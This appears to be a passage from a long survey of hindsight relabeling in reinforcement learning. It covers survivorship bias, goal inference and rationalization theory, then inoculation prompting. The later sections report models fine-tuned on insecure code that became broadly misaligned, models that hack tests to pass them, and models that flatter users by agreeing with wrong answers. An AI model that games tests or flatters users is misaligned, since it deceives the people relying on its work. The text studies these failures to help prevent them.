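The same problem affects methods that use total reward as the target, such as the Decision Transformer. Several papers described it in 2022, soon after those methods became popular. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can’t Count on Luck*, use a gambling task with three actions:

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Large bet | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
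| Small bet | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| No bet | 1 every time | 1 |

The training data comes from an agent that chose at random. If a user asks for a reward of 5, the copying agent always makes the large bet, because every record with that reward comes from a large bet, and it loses 5 on average. If the user asks for 1, a third of the matching records come from the small bet and two thirds from not betting, so the agent makes the small bet a third of the time and averages −0.17. No amount of data changes these averages. In an experiment, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at best, although a reward of 1 was available every time.

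This is a direct reply to the argument by Furuta and colleagues that recorded actions are by definition optimal for whatever result they led to. A winning bet did end with a reward of 5, but placing another is a bad way to get 5. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a copying agent can reliably reach a target only if knowing that an attempt reached it reveals nothing further about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A reward of 5 doesn't meet this condition, since it reveals that the bet paid off, but "the agent made a large bet" does, since it depends only on the agent's action.

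Their own method, ESPER, groups past attempts so that knowing an attempt's group does not help predict the environment's next response. It then labels each attempt with the average reward of its group, so a winning large bet gets the label −5. ESPER earned the full reward of 1 on the gambling task. In Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes played at random, it averaged 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for the Decision Transformer.

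Like ESPER, the method in *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) keeps relabeling but restricts the labels to what the agent controlled. In the paper's example, one action has a 1% chance of a reward of 100, and another always gives 10. An agent that copies the best result in the data chooses the first action, even though its average reward is only 1. To prevent this, the method learns labels that describe an attempt's future but requires that they contain no information about rewards or next situations beyond what the history and the action already reveal.

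Choosing targets more carefully would fix the problem in some of these examples, but not all. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a good action almost always earns a reward of 1 and a bad action almost always earns 0, but the agent that gathered the data nearly always took the bad one. Suppose the good action succeeds 99% of the time and the agent took it in 100 of 10,000 attempts, while the bad action succeeds 1% of the time and the agent took it in the other 9,900. Each action has 99 successes, so an agent that copies the successes chooses between the two at random and averages 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.99. The only other target in the data is a reward of 0, and aiming for that would do worse.

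Their main result bounds the gap between the reward a user asks for and the reward the agent gets:

gap ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

H is the length of the task, ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, and α is the share of past attempts that achieved the requested reward. The gap disappears when nothing is random. But when the requested reward is rare, α is small, and even a little randomness can make the gap large.

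Copying succeeds on standard benchmarks even though chance matters so much in these results. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*. They prove that repeated relabeling and copying lead to the best policy in an environment without randomness, and that behavior stays nearly optimal when the randomness is slight. Many popular test environments have little or no randomness. In other environments the method can be unstable. In one random environment, they found that a tiny change in the probabilities made the agent's success rate jump. Their proofs cover only environments with finitely many situations and actions, and some of the results about endless repetition need further conditions. In his 2019 paper, Schmidhuber, a coauthor, had already recommended using expected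 rather than actual rewards in random environments.

### Why value estimates are biased too

The bookkeeping argument, which was supposed to show that value learning doesn't present accidents as purposes, holds only for a goal that someone picks before the agent acts. It doesn't cover a relabeled goal, because the program picks that goal by looking at what happened.

Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, work out the size of the error. In simplified notation, the next situation s′ appears in the records labeled g′ with probability

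P(s′ | s, a, g′) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g′ | s′) / P(g′ | s, a),

where P(g′ | ·) is the chance that the program will later choose g′ as the label. Next situations that made g′ easier to reach are therefore too common in the data. Suppose that a shortcut to a goal has a patch of ground that stops a robot 75% of the time. If the robot gets stuck, it never reaches the goal, so the program never writes that goal into the record. Every relabeled record with that goal shows a robot that got through. The ratio for getting through is 1 / 0.25 = 4, and a 25% chance looks like a certainty.

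Schramm and colleagues call this survivorship bias and describe the result as a tendency to "run red lights". In one of their tests, a simulated car that had to pass a traffic light learned to drive through on red when trained with ordinary Hindsight Experience Replay.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, give a more extreme example. They add an action to an environment that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there permanently. The jump rarely reaches any chosen place, but relabeling makes it look like a good way to reach wherever the agent lands, so the agent learns to jump whatever its goal is. Suppose there are 1,000 places, the agent always jumps, and the program stores four relabeled copies beside each original. The jump has a 0.1% chance of reaching any given place, but about 80% of the records for that place are successes. Keeping the failures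 in the buffer helps very little here because relabeled successes outnumber them about four to one.

Blier and Ollivier prove that Hindsight Experience Replay overvalues the jump for every goal. They also prove that the method has no such bias in environments without randomness where every goal is reachable from everywhere, which helps explain why it works so well on robot arms. They add that the hindsight method of Rauber and colleagues has a similar bias, even though it keeps the commanded goal in the calculation.

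The correction in *USHER* gives the network two goals, one that guided the agent's actions and one for computing the reward, and relabels only the second. It mixes in some reward goals chosen at random, regardless of the outcome, so that the records also include failures to reach the goal. It then weights each record to cancel the ratio above. The corrected car waited at the light. With the correction, a robot throwing a ball in uncertain wind hit its target 75% of the time, compared with 55% under ordinary relabeling. In another test, a wheeled robot could take a short route that was sometimes blocked. With ordinary relabeling it drove into the obstacle repeatedly, while the corrected robot hit it once and then went around. The correction needs about two and a half times as many network evaluations, and its proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation.

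Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, named this kind of problem "hindsight bias", a term they took from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He found in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overrate how predictable it was. Lanka and Wu used the term for a different error. Relabeling a record assumes that the agent would have taken the same actions under the new goal, which is often unlikely. To correct for this, they make the rewards in relabeled records higher than the real ones, so that the policy moves towards the relabeled behavior. This sped up learning on two simulated tasks with a robot arm. It does not address survivorship bias, and in a risky environment it would probably make the agent even more optimistic.

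### Outcomes the agent did not cause

Relabeling can credit an agent with an outcome it did not cause. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that has to push a block to a target. Early in training it usually misses the block. The block stays where it started, so relabeling makes that position the goal and records a success. The best behavior for that goal is to leave the block alone, which is the opposite of what the robot needs to learn. Similarly, when a robot playing air hockey misses the puck, the puck slides to the robot's end of the table, and relabeling rewards the robot for missing it.

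This can happen without randomness. The recorded actions are optimal for the relabeled goal, so the values learned from them are correct, but the data fills up with goals that nobody would ever command.

Their filter asks what would have happened without a possible cause. If removing object i from the scene changes the probability of what object j did next, then i interacted with j:

P(next state of j | scene) ≠ P(next state of j | scene without i).

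A network learns to predict the next state with various objects missing, and the program uses it to test each moment of an attempt for interactions. The program then looks for a chain of interactions that leads from the robot's actions to the target object, perhaps through other objects. It can relabel the attempt only if it finds such a chain, and the new goal must be a position that the object had after the robot affected it.

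On simulated pushing, air hockey and kitchen tasks, the filtered method learned at least as efficiently as the alternatives, and up to about four times as efficiently. The interaction test was wrong in roughly 5% to 11% of cases in the robot environments, but agents using it did about as well as agents given perfect information about contact. Chuck and colleagues warn that the filter may be harmful in driving or drone flight, where the aim is often to avoid touching anything.

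The filter shows that the robot affected the block, but not that it tried to. A robot that knocks the block across the table while reaching for something else passes the filter.

### What the failures would have taught

Most of these errors arise because a relabeled record shows that an action led to an outcome, but the learner also needs to know how often the same action failed to produce it. In the example with 10,000 attempts, the good and bad actions look equally useful because each has 99 successes, but the good action failed once and the bad one failed 9,801 times. Both Eysenbach and colleagues' division by π_N and the random goals in *USHER* restore this information.

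A simpler idea is to label some attempts as failures at everything. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a small world where an agent learned to move far to the left or far to the right. They compared labeling every position as a success for one direction with labeling only the outermost positions as successes and the rest as failures. The stricter labels produced better policies when data was plentiful but worse ones when it was scarce. If the agent is never told to fail, labeling an attempt as a failure amounts to discarding it, so the network trains on better but fewer examples and still learns nothing about which actions to avoid.

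*RELACE* uses hindsight with language models without turning any failure into a success. After an attempt, the model that produced it scores each of its own actions twice, once in the original context and once with the final observation added as the target. It does not generate any new actions. Each score is an average of the probabilities the model gives to the words of the action, and the credit depends on the ratio

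u = score with the outcome / score without it.

If the scores were exact probabilities, Bayes' rule would make this ratio equal to P(outcome | action) / P(outcome), the factor by which the action changed the chance of the outcome. In the two-action example, it would be 1.2 for the right action and 0.8 for the wrong one. An action that the model would have taken anyway gets no extra credit for looking sensible afterwards.

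The program divides each ratio by the average for the attempt, limits extreme values and multiplies the result by the attempt's real reward. Actions in an attempt with no reward therefore score zero, however reasonable they look in hindsight. The program then compares actions that the model took in the same observed situation across several attempts at the same task, so a zero can count against an action.

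On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a small model completed 73.8% of tasks when training compared actions without hindsight. Weighting by the hindsight score alone raised this to 75.8%, and the full method with the ratio reached 79.4%, so the second score seems to matter, though the differences are modest. In ALFWorld, success rose from 90.9% to 96.4%.

The paper describes the weights as "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution", and the caution is justified. Early in training on WebShop, the average score was about 0.92 without the outcome and 0.24 with it. Exact probabilities should rise on average when the true outcome is known, because it is evidence for the actions that led to it. The scores reflect how plausible the model rates an action given a particular prompt, which can differ from what the action caused.

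### Mistaken beliefs or false aims

Defenders of relabeling can accept all of these results and still reject the charge that it turns accidents into purposes, because the errors concern what actions cause. An agent that jumps to a random place does so because it overestimates its chance of landing on the goal it was given, and nothing suggests that it wants to be frozen somewhere else. The repairs support this reading, since they make the car stop at the light by changing how the program weights or selects its records, without changing the commanded goals. However, the experimenters trained the corrected agents with the repair in place. They did not show the true risk to an agent that already ran red lights and see whether it stopped, which would better test whether the error was only a mistaken belief.

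This defense works best for value learning, where the network's estimates are separate from the goal it receives. A copying network maps a situation and a goal directly to an action, so it has no such separation. When the agent in the nine-to-one example takes action 1 whatever its instructions, an observer can't tell from its behavior whether it misjudges its actions or prefers goal 1. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior, faces the same ambiguity. If this counts as a false aim, it comes from a goal the agent really was given nine times out of ten, which copying extended to its other tasks, and not from an accident the agent mistook for a purpose.

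Whether mistaken beliefs lead to false aims is largely untested. Most of the agents in these experiments were simulated robots, game players or small tables of numbers, which could not describe what they were trying to do. *RELACE* trained language models but measured only how often they completed their tasks. If a model puts a cup in the fridge and stops, its success rate is the same whether it is wrong about what cooling a cup requires or has learned that doing part of an errand is enough.

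## The view that goals can be inferred from what was done

The defenders and critics described so far agree that the agent's real goal was the one it was given and that the new label came afterwards. A third view infers the goal from the behavior. Someone who watches a neighbor walk to a bakery, buy a loaf and go home will conclude, without being told, that the neighbor wanted bread. On this view, relabeling applies the same reasoning to machines. The program looks for the goal that best explains what the agent did, so the label is a conclusion from evidence, possibly a mistaken one, rather than a pretense.

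*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) expressed mathematically the idea that goals can be inferred from what was done. Two years later, *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* showed how copying can fail.

### Which task explains the attempt

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behavior that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. To do this, it needs an assumption about how an agent with a given task behaves. Eysenbach and colleagues use a standard one, in which agents usually do well at their task but not always, so a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its return rises:

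P(τ | ψ) = P(the world's responses in τ) × exp(R(τ, ψ)) / Z(ψ).

Here τ is a trajectory, ψ is a task, and R(τ, ψ) is the return that the trajectory earns on that task. Z(ψ) is the sum of the numerator over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each task once the trajectory is known:

P(ψ | τ) ∝ P(ψ) × exp(R(τ, ψ) − log Z(ψ)).

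The prior P(ψ) is how common the task is before anyone looks at the attempt. The factor for the world's responses drops out because it is the same for every task, which is also why Hindsight Experience Replay can swap goals.

The remaining term, log Z, measures how easily an agent can get a high return on a task. It is large if many trajectories have high returns and small if few do. Suppose a trajectory returns 10 on an easy task and 8 on a hard one, and the two tasks are equally common.

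| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 10 | 8 |
| log Z | 10 | 5 |
| Return minus log Z | 0 | 3 |
| Exponential of the difference | 1 | 20.1 |
| Probability | 5% | 95% |

The trajectory earned a higher return on the easy task, but almost any agent could have done that. A return of 8 on the hard task is surprising unless the agent was trying for it. (A return can exceed log Z, as it does here, if the environment happened to respond unusually well.) Without the log Z term, the easy task would get 88% of the probability.

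Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this formula brings the recorded pairs of tasks and trajectories as close as any choice of labels can to the pairs an ideal agent would produce. Keeping the original labels is one such choice, so the inferred labels are never further from the ideal than the original ones. If the agent is already ideal, its original labels fit and relabeling adds nothing.

### What goes wrong without the correction

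A simpler program might label each trajectory with the task on which it earned the highest return. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) describes an extreme case in which one task always gives one more point of reward per step than any other. Every trajectory is then labeled with that task, whatever the agent did, and the network never gets a relabeled example of any other task.

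Eysenbach and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure. They had demonstrations of a simulated cheetah running at various speeds, and they added a constant bonus to the reward for one of the speeds. Without the log Z term, the program labeled far too many demonstrations with that speed, and a network trained to copy them did poorly. Including the term canceled the bonus, which raised the return and log Z by the same amount.

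Calculating log Z exactly would mean summing over every possible trajectory, so programs estimate it from a batch of stored data or use a substitute. The method in *Generalized Hindsight* draws some candidate tasks at random, ranks the new trajectory against the agent's recent ones on each task, and picks the task where it ranks highest. Another version, which needs less computation, subtracts the current policy's expected return on each task from the trajectory's return. Both versions correct for difficulty, but they measure it by what this agent usually achieves, whereas log Z depends on what is possible. On simulated movement and robot-arm tasks, the ranking method ended with better performance than the alternatives, in some cases after a fifth as much experience.

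*Spinning Straw into Gold* also keeps easy goals from dominating by reweighting examples, but this only changes how often the network is trained on each one. It does not identify the goal that best explains the behavior.

### What the final state can and cannot reveal

The formula matches the final-state rule in Hindsight Experience Replay only if the reward is 0 when the attempt ends at the goal and minus infinity when it ends anywhere else. Since exp(−∞) is 0, every goal the agent missed gets a probability of 0, and the final state gets a probability of 1.

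A finite penalty gives a less certain answer. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, all equally common and equally easy, and a miss costs 5 points. Each missed goal then has a weight of exp(−5), or about 0.0067, and the final state has a probability of

1 / (1 + 99 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.60.

The other 40% is spread over the places the agent did not end up, including the one it was told to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with an infinite penalty is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about".

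The infinite penalty is also a poor basis for judging what an agent wanted, because no prior evidence can outweigh it. By this reasoning, a hockey player whose shot went to the right of the net cannot have been aiming at the net, even if the whole team heard the coach call for a goal. In the kitchen example, the final-state rule excludes the original errand as an explanation, while a reward that gave partial credit for cooling the cup would keep it possible.

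The final-state rule also fails to account for bad luck. In the earlier example with two actions, many of the records labeled "goal 1" came from unlucky attempts at goal 2, yet under the rule the agent certainly wanted goal 1 in all of them. By the measure in the 2020 proof, these labels are a great improvement, since every record now ends at its goal, as an ideal agent's would. Yet training the agent to copy the relabeled records made it worse. The proof is about how well the labels fit the trajectories, and a better fit does not guarantee that a network will learn a better policy.

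Inferred labels helped in experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues. On six simulated goal-reaching tasks, the agent learned at least as fast with inferred labels as with any other kind. Final-state labels were sometimes worse than random ones. When the experimenters made rewards extremely rare on two of the tasks, only the agent with inferred labels made progress.

A small grid world helps explain the advantage. The data contained one walk from A to B and another from C to D, and the two paths crossed. Final-state relabeling labels the first steps out of A only with goal B. The inference method also labels them with goal D, because an agent could follow the first path to the crossing and then take the second. With both labels, the agent learned to reach every goal. The paper describes B and D as "likely intentions" from A, but no walk in the data went from A to D. The label D shows that those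 first steps would have been useful for reaching D, which is the kind of conditional fact the bookkeeping view relies on. It is little evidence of what the walker wanted.

The case for reading labels as intentions is stronger when a competent agent produced the behavior. In other experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues took demonstrations from trained agents and from a robot-manipulation dataset, removed the task labels and inferred new ones. A network that copied the demonstrations with the inferred labels earned much more reward than one that copied them without labels, which did no better than chance. However, the comparison measured reward, not how often the inferred label matched the demonstrator's actual task.

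### People who explain their own actions

People also infer their own goals from their actions. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) tries to explain why. Psychologists usually treat rationalization as a fault, and some cases are hard to see any other way. For example, people think a lottery ticket is more likely to win once they have bought it. Cushman is puzzled that people come to believe their rationalizations, as well as telling them to others.

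His answer starts from the fact that reasoning is only one influence on behavior. An infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then constructs and adopts a belief that would have made the retreat sensible, it has learned something true. The explanation is a fiction, because no such belief caused the retreat, but it is useful because the instinct evolved in response to real falls, and the new belief makes some of the information in that instinct available to deliberate reasoning.

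Cushman extends this to social norms and habits. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid certain seafood because of a taboo, and most of the forbidden species are toxic. A woman who concludes from her own avoidance that the food is dangerous can go beyond the taboo and keep it away from babies and sick people. (Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer reply that in interviews most of the women already said the food was risky, so the example may show ordinary reasoning.) A tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving may likewise come to see the habit as a way to pressure an opponent, and can then plan with that in mind.

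The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning is explicit. Cushman writes the inference as

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs).

The first factor on the right is how well a set of desires and beliefs would explain the action. The second is the prior, and without it the method would go badly wrong. Someone who jumps back from a snake could explain the jump equally well by a belief that snakes bite or a belief that they shoot crossbows, and only prior knowledge rules out the crossbows. Cushman does not claim that people carry out this calculation. Simpler mental processes might approximate it.

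The formula assumes that the action came from reasoning, but it can produce a useful answer even when the action did not. Cushman's theory therefore differs from the idea that relabeling discovers an agent's intentions, because the person who jumped back had no relevant intention to discover. The answer is useful if the beliefs and desires the person adopts afterwards are good ones to have. By that standard, a label can be false about the attempt and still be worth training on.

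### Dissonance and self-perception

Two older theories explain many of the same findings. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people find it unpleasant when their actions conflict with their beliefs and desires. They can't undo the action, so they change the beliefs or desires. In a common type of experiment, people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards, they value the chosen item more and the rejected one less.

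Daryl Bem's self-perception theory leaves out the discomfort. According to Cushman's summary, Bem thought that people have no direct access to the causes of their behavior, so they infer their own attitudes from what they do, much as they would infer a stranger's. On this account, the inference changes people's view of themselves but not their underlying attitudes.

Cushman thinks the evidence is against Bem on both points. People report discomfort, and physical measurements support these reports. They also choose the preferred object more often later, which suggests that the preference itself has changed. He objects that Festinger's dissonance theory explains how people rationalize but not why they evolved to do so, much as hunger explains how people are driven to eat but not what food is for. He therefore regards his own theory as largely compatible with dissonance.

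He also gives an example in which reducing dissonance would be a terrible idea. Someone wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and goes to the living room by mistake. Concluding that the cookies are in the living room would make the belief consistent with the action, but it would add a second error. If actions came only from sound reasoning or from blunders, rationalizing them would never help. It can help only because instincts, norms and habits also influence what people do.

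Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, in a commentary published with the article, argue that self-perception and dissonance apply to different situations. People with weak attitudes may infer those attitudes from their behavior, and the commentators think Cushman's theory fits these cases. People with strong attitudes feel a conflict and want to end it. Ending it lets them act without wavering, whether or not the new belief is true.

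### Predictability, error and causes that come too late

Other commentators agree that rationalization is useful but doubt that this is because it improves reasoning. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think it protects people's reputations. They point to evidence that people feel less dissonance about private actions than public ones, and that having to justify a choice can lead people to pick a worse option that is easier to defend. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka suggest that it makes people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners. In one of their studies, people adjusted their judgment of danger to fit their moral judgment. They thought that a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same.

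Cushman accepts much of this in his reply. He distinguishes self-serving rationalization, which makes people look good and generally harms their reasoning, from a "self-benefitting" kind that carries useful information. He adds predictability and communication to the benefits of the second kind. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any harmful rationalization a critic cites can be classed as self-serving. Cushman leaves open whether the two kinds share a mechanism. Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg argue that the claim of an overall benefit needs evidence about how often each kind occurs and how much harm it does. They expect rationalization to do badly in decisions that give little feedback, such as saving for retirement.

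A related objection is that rationalization can entrench whatever a person already does. Stanford and colleagues imagine someone who walks a dog along the road and decides afterwards that the river path must be frightening. The next day, the person has both the original impulse to avoid the river and the new fear. They avoid the river again, explain this by an even greater fear, and may eventually be terrified of a harmless path. Relabeling can produce a similar loop when each round of training shapes the behavior that the next round relabels. This happened to the agent that was told to reach goal 1 nine times out of ten.

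In his reply, Cushman proposes that the mind gives priority to whichever source is more reliable in the situation, which would limit such loops. A trustworthy instinct could correct a belief, and a trustworthy belief could correct a habit. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake could then dismiss the jump as a mistake. Cushman leaves how the mind would judge reliability to further work. The log Z term cannot help a relabeling program dismiss behavior in this way, because it adjusts for the difficulty of a task and not for whether the behavior deserves to be explained.

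Walter Veit, Joe Dewhurst and colleagues describe the traditional worry that a belief formed after an action cannot have caused it. Cushman can accept this, since he already calls the explanation a fiction. In another commentary, Adina Roskies argues that once people adopt the new beliefs, those beliefs help cause their later actions, and explanations of those later actions that cite the beliefs will be true.

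The same applies to a relabeled agent. The goal "put a mug in a fridge" did not cause the attempt that was later labeled with it. After training on such labels, an agent may put a mug in a fridge because it was instructed to, so similar labels may be true of later attempts, but this doesn't change what caused the first one.

### Behavior worth explaining

Several commentators complain that the laboratory evidence for rationalization is weak. In one experiment, people believed they had unconsciously chosen between two holiday destinations, but the experimenter had assigned one at random. Their rating of the "chosen" place rose by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. In studies of choice blindness, people go further and defend choices they never made. Cushman replies that the effect in the holiday experiment should be small, because a random choice contains no information about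 which place is nicer and a sensible person would learn little from it.

This reply also limits the view that goals can be inferred from behavior. Instincts, norms and habits are worth rationalizing because evolution, culture or reward has already shaped them. Nothing has yet shaped an untrained agent's movements, so when a robot arm flails and misses the block, its motion contains no knowledge about blocks to extract.

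The inference formula normally compares only tasks, so it cannot show that an agent had none. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten rooms, and an observer thinks it equally likely that the agent is wandering at random or heading for one of the rooms, with no room favored. The agent ends up in room 3. A wandering agent would end up there 10% of the time, and so would an agent with a destination, since there is a one in ten chance that its destination was room 3. The observer has therefore learned nothing about whether the agent had a destination. The final-state rule still gives room 3 as the goal because it leaves out the possibility of wandering.

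Relabeling works even on aimless behavior. The Decision Transformer, for example, learned shortest paths from random walks. Relabeling could not have recovered the agent's goals there, because it had none, so such successes fit the bookkeeping view better.

Inferring goals from behavior is more promising for language models, because training on human text has already shaped how they behave. But if the behavior is orderly enough to reveal a goal, that goal may well be the original task. A relabeler that lists only completed goals can never list that task after a failed attempt.

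## The view that labels should be chosen to shape what is learned

A fourth group of researchers treats the label as a training tool, and may prefer an inaccurate request if it leads to better behavior.

Experiments with insecure code show that the request in the training data can affect what a model learns. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe a finished language model that was fine-tuned (trained further) on code with hidden security flaws and then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behavior leads to bad behavior on unrelated topics. The original study of the effect did not find it when users in the training data asked for the insecure code for educational purposes, even though the model was still learning to write flawed code.

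### Making bad behavior unsurprising

In October 2025, two groups published a technique based on this idea, and both call it inoculation prompting. A developer who has to train on data containing an unwanted behavior adds a request for that behavior to the prompts and leaves the recorded answers unchanged. When users later prompt the model without that request, the behavior should be rarer than if the model had trained on the original prompts.

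Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried it on a harmless example. They rewrote the answers to school math problems in capitalized Spanish, and GPT-4.1 learned from them to use both Spanish and capitals for other questions. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals, even though the training data contained no capitalized English. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the trained model often used Spanish without it but almost never used capitals.

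Their explanation is that the request makes the behavior less surprising. Training on an answer reduces the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. Suppose a model would choose Spanish 1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to. Choosing Spanish adds about 4.6 to the loss without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so with the instruction the model has little left to learn about Spanish. The capitals are still surprising, so the model learns to use them generally.

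To test this, Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on more German answers. The model still spoke Spanish as Bob when these answers came with the prompt "You are Alice", but started speaking German as Bob when they came with an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt. A similar test with capital letters gave a weaker result.

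When training models on insecure code, Tan and colleagues used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the assistant as malicious, which greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so the prompt mainly stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other topics. A prompt describing an assistant whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports the same pattern in three smaller models, where a strong request cut the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

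### Labels that work without being true

An inoculation prompt does not have to describe the data accurately. One of the datasets Tan and colleagues used consists of answers expressing unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it also caused some misalignment, which the prompt about a malicious assistant reduced even though none of the answers were malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model interprets the answers as showing ill intent anyway, and that the prompt provides an explanation for that intent.

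Another of their experiments is harder to explain in terms of intent. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. A copy of the model trained on these lists named the owl its favorite animal about 25% of the time, compared with 10% before training. Using either a prompt about loving owls or one about hating them during training prevented the change, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The model may have learned only to give more weight to the word "owl".

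A member of the other founding team came to doubt that labels work by being accurate. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about the team's work, this person said the original theory was that the instructions should match whatever training reinforced, so that the model would still be doing as it was told. The new theory is that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a bad persona. If that is right, an exaggerated label may protect better than an accurate one.

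### Choosing a request before training

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), the other founding paper, examines which requests work best. In one experiment, a small base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) was trained on Python solutions that passed the visible test only by returning the expected value. This is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how work is scored. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid a particular programming language, did much worse.

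Another experiment studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. In the training data, users proposed correct answers to math problems and the model praised them. A model trained on this data also agreed with wrong answers. Stating in the training prompts that the user was correct generally reduced the problem. Adding an instruction to praise the user made the model praise less but agree just as often. Changing "behave" to "respond" in one instruction made it much less effective.

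Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate request brought out the unwanted behavior before training, and compared this with how well the request protected the model.

| Training data | Model | Unwanted behavior | Correlation between elicitation and protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written to pass one test | Mixtral Instruct | Reward hacking | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating reviews higher if they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
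| Praise for correct math answers | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with wrong answers | 0.57 |
| Toxic but persuasive Reddit replies | Qwen 2 7B base | Harassment | 0.69 |

Requests that elicited more of the behavior generally protected better, so a developer can compare candidates without training a model on each.

They explain this with a simple model. Let T be how much of a behavior the model shows, and T* the level that training pushes it towards. Training under a request closes the gap between T* and what the request already elicits. A fraction k of that change carries over to prompts without the request:

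T after training, no request = T before training, no request + k × (T* − T before training, with request).

Suppose a model hacks 10% of the time by default, training pushes it towards 80%, and k is 0.8. Ordinary training raises its default rate to 80%. A request that elicits hacking 30% of the time leaves a gap of 50 points, so the default rate rises by 0.8 × 50 = 40 points, to 50%. A request that elicits hacking 80% of the time leaves no gap, so the default rate stays at 10%. If the request elicits hacking 90% of the time, training with that request lowers the default rate to 2%.

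The same formula predicts when inoculation will keep a model from learning something useful. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on brief, playful answers, using prompts that included an instruction to be brief. The model learned to be playful but not brief. When the answers were playful and empathetic and the prompts included an instruction to be playful, it learned neither trait, because an instruction to be playful also tends to make answers more empathetic. Across 32 comparisons in this setting, k was usually close to 1.

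The formula does not explain the result with Python solutions. None of the requests made the base model hack before training, so training still had the whole gap to close, yet the requests protected the model anyway. A small k could explain this, but then unrelated instructions should have worked about as well. Perhaps the model learned what the request meant during training and then associated the hacking with it.

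### Behavior from one prompt, training under another

These experiments used answers written in advance. Wichers and colleagues also proposed a version for reinforcement learning, in which the model answers an ordinary prompt x and then trains on its answer y under a different prompt x′. This closely resembles hindsight relabeling, with x as the commanded goal and x′ as the new label.

Azarbal and colleagues developed this idea under the name recontextualization. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes it as having a model produce answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then training the model on those answers under prompts that permit it. According to Tan and colleagues, this can reduce specification gaming, in which a model meets a task's literal requirements but not its purpose.

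The main difference from hindsight relabeling is how the label is chosen. Hindsight Experience Replay needs a goal that the attempt reached, whereas a permissive prompt can be added to every answer, good or bad, so nobody has to detect the misbehavior first. A commenter in the forum discussion found it implausible that adding the prompt to good answers could be safe. When Wichers and colleagues added such prompts to clean data, they found no significant loss in task performance, but one model became worse at following other instructions.

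Recontextualization also avoids a problem with ordinary inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model told that cheating is allowed may try more cheats and be rewarded for them. The drawback is that the model is trained on an answer under a different prompt from the one that produced it. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general requests work well when a model trains on answers it gave to those same requests, while supervised fine-tuning seems to need specific ones. This may be because an answer the model gave to a request is already fairly likely under that request. An answer from elsewhere might show a kind of cheating that a general request would rarely produce, so the model would still have more to learn from it.

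The best-known use of inoculation is at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's late-2025 study of reward hacking in its production training, inoculation reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Africa and Holmes, citing Anthropic's risk reports, write that the company used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure against misaligned generalization in Claude Mythos Preview.

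### What the request leaves behind

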